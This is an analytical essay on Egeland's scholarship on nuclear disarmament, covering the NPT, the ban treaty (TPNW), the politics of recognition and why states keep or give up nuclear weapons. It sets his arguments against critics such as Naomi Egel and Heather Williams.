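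They arrived at this by asking what the existing rules already forbid. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to a nuclear bomb as to any other weapon. So does the rule against causing soldiers unnecessary suffering, which matters because radiation goes on harming people long after the fighting. Together, these rules would prohibit nearly every conceivable use. However, in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not rule out that using a nuclear weapon might be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, and one of its judges, Stephen Schwebel, thought a nuclear strike on a submarine far out at sea "might well be lawful".

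The law on possession was simpler. As British prime minister, Tony Blair had claimed that the NPT gave Britain the right to have nuclear weapons. Nystuen and Egeland accepted, with some hedging, that he was legally correct, because an obligation to negotiate disarmament is not a prohibition. They set out four remedies without saying which they preferred, ranging from a single convention covering both prohibition and elimination to a stand-alone ban that would come before any weapons were destroyed. Governments adopted a stand-alone ban the following year. The legal argument shows what such a treaty could add, but Egeland needs the theory of recognition to explain why so many governments wanted one that the nuclear powers would ignore.

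### Did protest prop up the hierarchy?

Egeland finds it ironic that protests against nuclear inequality in the first two waves helped that inequality last. New forums gave angry diplomats something to do other than leave the NPT, and new promises made the hierarchy look temporary again. Yugoslavia, which had threatened to withdraw, went on to preside over the special session. Egypt, which also played a leading part there, ratified the NPT a few years later. A diplomat quoted by the political scientist Maria Rublee said that for Egypt the "glitter factor" of a bomb had passed to leadership at the UN.

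Egeland admits that it is hard to know how much of a stabilising effect the protests had, because that depends on what would have happened without them. India led the campaign for disarmament but still built a bomb. Most governments have never seriously considered acquiring one, and they benefit from the NPT because it restrains their neighbours. They might have stayed in the treaty however badly the nuclear powers treated them. Liviu Horovitz, another scholar of the NPT, has concluded that its future depends much less on diplomacy than most observers think. If he is right, the special session eased discontent that would not have broken the treaty anyway.

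Egeland thought the TPNW might end the cycle. Each settlement had required bigger promises than the last, which the nuclear powers were never going to keep, so each disappointment was worse. In 1978 and 2000 the other states had in effect asked the five to justify their privilege by working to give it up, whereas the TPNW recognises no such privilege. In an article published after the thesis, Egeland borrows Hegel's phrase and calls the treaty a "negation of negation" because it rejects the nuclear powers' denial of the other states' equality.

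His own evidence also supports a less dramatic reading, in which the TPNW may have eased discontent much as the earlier settlements did, though it takes a different legal position. He thought the treaty had probably settled the third crisis, and he noted that African governments said it reinforced their commitment to the NPT. The same thing happened after 1978. The non-nuclear states had wanted recognition from the nuclear powers all along, but those powers refused to engage with the treaty, so Egeland wondered whether it could really satisfy the non-nuclear states.

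### Would interests or power explain it as well?

A theory based on interests predicts that governments build institutions to solve a shared problem, in this case the danger of nuclear war. Egeland argues that if this were so, they would have concentrated on modest, achievable measures, such as binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states or taking missiles off high alert. Some did ask for these, but they pushed much harder for abolition. The timing doesn't fit the theory either. The hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile arrived in the 1950s, before the NPT existed, and scientists warned of a "nuclear winter" in the early 1980s, when the institutions hardly changed. The end of the Cold War could explain the second wave, but not the other two.

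Theories based on power explain why the NPT favours the strong and why the strong neglected Article VI. They do not explain the waves, since the five nuclear powers' combined share of the world economy was about the same in 2017 as in the 1960s. China's rise had made up for the decline of Britain, France and Russia. A realist could answer that the waves don't need explaining because they forced nobody to disarm. Egeland sees some merit in this, but thinks the nuclear powers have at least had to change how they talk. British governments, for instance, now boast about how small their arsenal is.

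Egeland is too quick to dismiss interests as an explanation. The states in his three tiers differ in what they get from nuclear weapons as well as in status. An American ally gets some protection in return for running the risk of nuclear war, while Nigeria gets nothing. Its government would have good reason to want abolition even if its diplomats did not care about rank. Egeland objects that interests have stayed much the same since the 1960s and so cannot explain the treaty's timing, but the desire for equality has stayed much the same too. In his account, the credibility of the nuclear powers' promises rises and falls, and a government that wanted disarmament only for its own safety would also lose patience with broken promises. He concedes in a footnote that a broad theory of interests, one with room for ideas, would be hard to tell apart from his own.

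Recognition is the most convincing explanation where governments gave up something useful for the sake of equality, as when they enlarged the Geneva forum. Other cases are less clear. Egeland counts governments' hostility to President Carter's 1977 proposal to restrict access to plutonium as a symptom of the first crisis, but many of those governments also wanted the technology.

### The book and its reviewer

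*The Struggle for Abolition*, Egeland's book, extends the thesis's history to 2021. It has a 2025 copyright date and had been reviewed by June of that year. Like the thesis, it has one chapter on theory and three on history, and it makes recognisably the same argument.

Naomi Egel reviewed the book in *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots* (2025). She teaches international affairs at the University of Georgia and has co-written an article on the TPNW as a challenge to the nuclear hierarchy, so she was likely to be sympathetic. She praised the archival work and interviews, and valued the book for centring non-nuclear states in a history that scholars usually tell from Washington's perspective. She also highlighted Egeland's argument that concessions from the nuclear powers work better while other states still regard the system as legitimate. She liked how the book's long view reveals slow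 effects. For example, a 1996 model convention for abolishing nuclear weapons made no progress at the time, but campaigners and governments later built on it when they pursued the TPNW.

Egel's main reservation is that tying disarmament to recognition can lead people to undervalue progress made without the non-nuclear states. The superpowers' bilateral agreements disappointed the leading disarmament advocates partly because they had no part in the negotiations, yet they could be delighted by measures with little material effect. Egel also asks how separate nuclear diplomacy is from other international politics, since the crises Egeland describes often overlapped with wider disputes between former colonies and their former rulers.

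Her hardest question is about Sweden, which was among the most persistent advocates of disarmament during the Cold War but became less prominent afterwards, especially from 2010. It has not joined the TPNW, and it entered NATO in 2024. Nothing suggests that Sweden had by then received the recognition it wanted or seen enough progress on disarmament to be satisfied. Egeland's tiers can explain how Sweden behaves as an ally, but its enthusiasm had faded years before it joined NATO.

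## What does he think stands in the way of nuclear disarmament?

Since 2020 Egeland has written less about the governments that wanted the TPNW and more about why nuclear-armed states keep their weapons even though virtually every government says it wants a world without them. He blames habits of thought more than technology or bad timing, and he finds these habits among many people who sincerely want disarmament.

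### Did the world nearly disarm after the Cold War?

Many supporters of disarmament look back fondly on the late 1980s and the 1990s. The superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles and in 1991 to cut their long-range weapons. People usually conclude that governments should recover the cooperative spirit of those years and do the same again.

Egeland (2020), in *Who stole disarmament?*, calls this nostalgia for "a past that never was". He argues that after the Cold War, the nuclear powers had a new reason to keep their weapons, as a hedge against "future uncertainties". That reason always applies, because the future is always uncertain. He also thinks the nostalgia is harmful today because people use it to dismiss newer approaches, such as the effort to stigmatise nuclear weapons.

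The cuts were real, though, and Heather Williams, who directs a nuclear policy project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, credits the traditional approach with reducing the world's nuclear forces by about 90 per cent. Her *On Theories of Change* (2026) makes the fullest recent case against the TPNW's strategy. She and Egeland disagree partly because they measure different things. A government can retire thousands of surplus warheads without weakening its reasons for keeping the last few hundred. Williams cites Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, who explained that American planners made the cuts of the 1990s after concluding from new threat assessments that they could manage with fewer weapons. She concedes that the traditional approach has no clear route from low numbers to zero.

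Egeland therefore has strong grounds for denying that the 1990s put the world on course for abolition. But the approach he criticises produced those cuts, and anyone who worries about how many people a nuclear war would kill has good reason to value them.

### What do the pragmatists believe?

Egeland (2021) argues in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* that the self-described pragmatists in the debate over a nuclear ban treaty have an ideology too. Australia's delegation at the United Nations rejected the proposed treaty in 2015, saying that Australians were known "as pragmatists, not ideologues". The French accused the ban's supporters of being ideological, and the American, Russian and Chinese delegations also presented themselves as the practical ones. Egeland uses "ideology" for the "imaginary maps" people rely on to make sense of the world, which are hard to notice from the inside. He doesn't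 mean that the pragmatists are lying or deluded.

Egeland thinks the range of ideas about nuclear weapons that influential people are willing to consider has been shrinking since the late 1950s and early 1960s. Until then, well-known scholars and diplomats had proposed world government, complete nuclear disarmament and international ownership of the weapons. American officials then settled on a middle course between abolition and a free-for-all, made up of deterrence, cautious arms control and protection for allies.

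His main evidence is a close reading of five columns in the *Wall Street Journal*, published between 2007 and 2013. Their authors were two former American secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry and the former senator Sam Nunn. Many readers took the columns as a revival of the abolitionist cause, but Egeland finds five older ideas in them:

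- Abolition is a distant vision, like a mountaintop that climbers cannot yet see.
- Until the world gets there, nuclear deterrence keeps it stable, so the United States must look after its arsenal.
- Responsible states must keep the weapons out of dangerous hands.
- The world is on the edge of a new and more dangerous nuclear era.
- The way forward is a series of practical steps, such as a ban on nuclear tests and an end to producing material for bombs.

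The last two ideas are hard to reconcile. Diplomats have promoted most of the practical steps since the 1960s or earlier and have completed none of them. The test-ban treaty, usually described as the first step, has not entered into force. Egeland argues that if the present is as dangerous as the four men believed, decades of following this approach presumably helped make it so.

He finds that the five ideas rest on two assumptions about nature. One is that states naturally want nuclear weapons. Experts speak of "restraint" when a country does without them, as if it were resisting an urge, and they borrowed "proliferation" from biology, where it describes growth that feeds itself. But only a minority of states have ever tried to get nuclear weapons, and eight of the ten that succeeded had done so by the end of the 1970s.

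The other assumption is that the weapons automatically give their owners power over others. Egeland points out that Britain's nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falklands, and Israel's did not prevent the Yom Kippur War. American superiority did not make the Afghan, Serbian or Iraqi governments give in to Washington's demands. These cases count against extravagant claims about nuclear blackmail, but they do little to weaken the usual argument for deterrence. Its defenders say that nobody will invade Britain, and they don't expect Britain to use nuclear weapons over islands in the South Atlantic. Egeland has a better argument when he cites research on close calls, which suggests that the world has avoided nuclear war partly through luck.

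### Why does the arrangement survive if so few believe in it?

Egeland rejects the idea that non-nuclear governments were tricked, because they doubted the nuclear powers' promises from the start. He borrows an explanation from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who wrote that people often see through an ideology but go along with it because they expect resistance to fail. In the 1960s, for example, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara asked for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he believed Congress would not take a lower figure seriously.

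Other people keep up the pretence because they fear what would happen if it ended. Richard Butler, a former Australian ambassador for disarmament, was certain that several countries would start weapons programmes if the nuclear powers admitted they had been lying about disarmament. Egeland infers that Butler already knew they were lying and saw it as his job to keep others from hearing it.

He also blames the think tanks, university programmes and campaign groups that work on nuclear dangers. He says they argue energetically about details while policing which proposals count as serious. In 2009, for example, Germany's new coalition government promised to work for the removal of American nuclear weapons from its soil. Experts in London and Paris, including three former British and American officials, attacked the plan, and the government backed down. It isn't clear that the experts changed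 the outcome, since allied governments had more direct ways of putting pressure on Berlin.

His figures on the press have a similar weakness. He counted 728 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019 containing the phrase "nuclear weapon" or "nuclear weapons". Just over two thirds were about Iran or North Korea, while only 30 mentioned arsenal rebuilding or arms racing by the United States and other established nuclear powers. But in those years North Korea tested its most powerful bomb, Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un, and the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement. Reporters would have covered these events whatever their ideology, so a count from quieter years would be a better test.

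Egeland finds all or most of the five ideas in documents as different as the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear strategy, the UN secretary-general's disarmament agenda and the 2020 announcement of the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. This supports his claim that the ideas are everywhere, but it also makes the category very broad, since it includes people who disagree about matters as important as whether to buy new missiles. Showing that a belief suits the powerful also doesn't show that it is false. Egeland says that exposing a hidden truth is not his main aim, so his readers still need a separate argument about whether deterrence works.

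### Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty about to collapse?

Egeland disputes the "collapse thesis", his name for disarmament advocates' frequent warning that other states will leave the NPT and build nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers keep breaking their promises. He wrote in 2021 that support for the treaty was at an all-time high and that nuclear weapons were spreading more slowly than before. Experts had predicted a wave of new nuclear states in the 1970s, but it never came.

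He thinks the warning also harms the advocates' own cause, because it portrays life without nuclear weapons as a painful sacrifice that any country might abandon at short notice, and because it makes diplomats desperate for agreement on almost any terms. Fear for the treaty led its members to agree on 13 "practical steps" in 2000. The nuclear powers did not carry them out, and the 2005 conference failed. In 2010 the same fear led members to agree on another document with largely the same commitments, and the 2015 conference also failed.

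Egeland expected the next conference to follow the same pattern and succeed, though he was unsure how the TPNW would affect it. The pandemic delayed the conference until 2022, when Russia blocked the final document. The NPT survived this second failure in a row. That fits his larger point that the treaty depends less on these documents than diplomats suppose, but it also adds to the doubts about his earlier argument that new institutions helped hold the treaty together.

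Williams is more worried than Egeland. She cites a 2024 poll in which 71 per cent of South Koreans supported building their own nuclear weapons, and she fears that the NPT could slowly become a "zombie treaty" with little power to restrain anyone. However, she attributes the pressure to build weapons to a more dangerous world and doubts about American protection. South Koreans who want a bomb because of North Korea are not protesting about slow disarmament, so the poll gives little support to the version of the collapse thesis that Egeland attacks. If their government built one, he would still have to revise his optimistic view that nuclear weapons are spreading slowly.

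### Why have some states given up the bomb?

Scholars had written little about what might lead a nuclear-armed state to disarm when Egeland took up the question in "A Theory of Nuclear Disarmament" (2022), which won him the Brodie Prize. He defines disarmament as physically dismantling one state's arsenal and destroying or converting the programme behind it. The state can keep some nuclear facilities, plutonium and enriched uranium. His theory is easier to test than one about a world without nuclear weapons, because individual countries have disarmed in this sense.

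Very few states have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were left with Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and they had sent the last of these to Russia by the end of 1996.

Egeland doubts some scholars' view that the three post-Soviet states had little choice but to disarm. These scholars argue that the states lacked reliable systems for commanding the weapons, so Russia might have destroyed the arsenals in a surprise attack before anyone could order a response. Egeland thinks the three could have built simple command systems fairly quickly if their leaders had wanted to. Until those were ready, the governments could have announced that officers in the field had orders to answer any attack with short-range nuclear weapons. No attacker could have been sure of destroying every weapon, especially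 in Belarus and Ukraine, which had large arsenals.

The stopgap was less practical than he makes it sound. It relied on officers trained in the Soviet forces to obey new governments rather than Moscow, and Russia had taken back the short-range weapons by mid-1992. But Egeland only needs to show that giving up the arsenals was a political decision, and a determined government would at least have tried to keep them.

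After reviewing the main explanations for the known cases, he concludes that the best available evidence points to two necessary conditions for disarmament: adversarial politics, in which people fight openly over whether to keep the weapons instead of seeking consensus, and stigmatisation, which makes the weapons a source of shame. Both conditions are plausible. Nuclear weapons have defenders in armed forces, laboratories and companies, and somebody has to defeat those defenders politically. A leader who thinks the bomb brings prestige has another reason to keep it.

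But four countries that disarmed within a few years of each other, three of which had not built their own weapons, are weak evidence that shame and conflict are "necessary" for disarmament. South Africa fits the theory well, since it was an international outcast and the bomb was one more obstacle to normal relations with other countries. Ukraine also received money and security assurances, so stigma was at most part of the reason it disarmed. The cases can show that shame and conflict were present when these states disarmed, but not that disarmament will always require them.

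Ukraine is the most famous of these cases, but Russia's invasion has made it a much less attractive model. Many people now think Ukraine's decision was a mistake, whatever its leaders' reasons were in the 1990s.

Williams suggests a different condition, observing that states seldom abandon a weapon with a unique military use until they have something at least as good to replace it. She writes that engineered diseases might one day replace nuclear weapons, or AI might produce an alternative, and that neither would necessarily make the world safer. Replacement explains why states gave up many older weapons, but not why four countries gave up nuclear ones, because none of the four had an equivalent replacement.

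### Could the ban treaty help?

Egeland accepts that the TPNW cannot force any state to give up nuclear weapons, but he expects it to work by changing what counts as normal. The official rules of the nuclear order already favour disarmament, but an unwritten rule lets the five recognised powers keep their weapons and decide when to negotiate. Supporters of the TPNW took the official rules literally and wrote the treaty to match, a tactic he calls "subversive overconformism". In 2016 Russia told the United Nations that some states possessed nuclear weapons with "absolute legitimacy". Egeland hopes the treaty will help turn those states into visible violators of an international norm.

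In *Nuclear Weapons and Adversarial Politics*, Egeland (2021) counts the treaty's divisiveness as one of its main strengths, though critics complain that the countries involved ought to be working together. He thinks the consensus in favour of abolition was fake, and that breaking it makes room for the real, open argument about security that his theory of disarmament requires.

Williams thinks the strategy rests on three doubtful assumptions. The first is that law drives disarmament. She notes that in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew from the landmine treaty, one of the models for the TPNW, because they felt threatened by Russia. Egeland relies less on law than this objection implies, since he sees the TPNW mainly as a focal point for political pressure. But the withdrawals are a problem for him too, because they suggest that frightened governments will put up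 with stigma.

Williams also doubts that states without nuclear weapons can influence those that have them. More than 70 countries have joined the TPNW, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to a nuclear alliance. Sweden and Switzerland had supported the earlier humanitarian conferences, yet a Swedish government inquiry advised against joining in 2019 and the Swiss government has repeatedly refused to join. Only about half of the members have submitted their required reports, and Kazakhstan, a member, hosts a range where Russia tested a nuclear-capable missile in 2023. Kazakhstan says this was allowed because the test involved no nuclear weapon. Williams credits campaigners with reviving public interest in parts of northern Europe but finds no sign that nuclear-armed states rely less on their weapons.

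Five years is a short time to judge such a treaty, as she acknowledges, and Egeland wrote in 2021 that its long-term effects were hard to predict. He was less careful when he took the nuclear powers' hostility as a sign that stigmatisation had merit. Governments also oppose treaties they find useless or harmful, so their hostility is weak evidence about whether this one is working.

The third assumption is that if some nuclear-armed states disarmed, the others would follow. Williams fears that campaigners would succeed only in democracies, leaving Russia, China and North Korea with their arsenals. ICAN, the coalition behind the ban, has 86 partner organisations in the United States and 57 in France, but only two in China and one in Russia.

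Williams quotes Egeland on this point. In a 2019 article, he argued that public pressure could just as well make democracies more willing to negotiate with the other nuclear powers as lead them to join the TPNW. She replies that the treaty has failed to attract new members, which doesn't address his point about negotiations. Still, there is little sign of negotiations either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Egeland's own theory also makes her objection harder to answer, because if disarmament requires an open political fight, it will be especially difficult in countries where the government can jail the people who start one.

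The two also differ over what to do next. Williams wants supporters of the ban to work with the nuclear powers to strengthen the NPT and reduce the risk of nuclear war. She calls this interim goal a "bridgehead", adapting Nunn's idea of a "base camp" below the cloud-covered summit of abolition. Egeland had criticised the same image five years earlier. Williams's programme also contains all five ideas he found in the newspaper columns: she wants abolition eventually, puts deterrence first for now, distinguishes between more and less responsible nuclear powers, warns that the nuclear order is under unprecedented pressure, and proposes practical steps. Ritchie, who has written with Egeland, argued in 2022 that this kind of "bridge building" can close down debate by denying that the two sides have a real conflict.

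Recognising the pattern does not refute Williams. Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine and China is rapidly expanding its arsenal, so there is more reason now than when Egeland wrote his article to treat nuclear powers differently from one another. Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich, whom Williams quotes, think the "emotional satisfaction" of achieving something against the powerful has sometimes led the ban's supporters to go too far. Egeland's theory of recognition explains that satisfaction, but a treaty can satisfy the states that wrote it without making other states disarm.

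Each side can also question the other's independence. Williams says that governments and institutions sympathetic to the TPNW have often paid for favourable research, and cites Egeland's 2019 article in a footnote to that sentence. Egeland once worked for an institute with such clients, but a European Union grant supported *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*. Williams's publisher is a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, though her paper carries a notice that her views are not necessarily those of the laboratory or the government.

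Williams complains, among other things, that the TPNW leaves open how inspectors would check that a state had disarmed. Egeland now works on that problem through the international verification partnership in which he has represented Norway. Williams counts the partnership as part of the step-by-step approach that Egeland spent years criticising, but a state that disarmed under the TPNW would need the same inspections.
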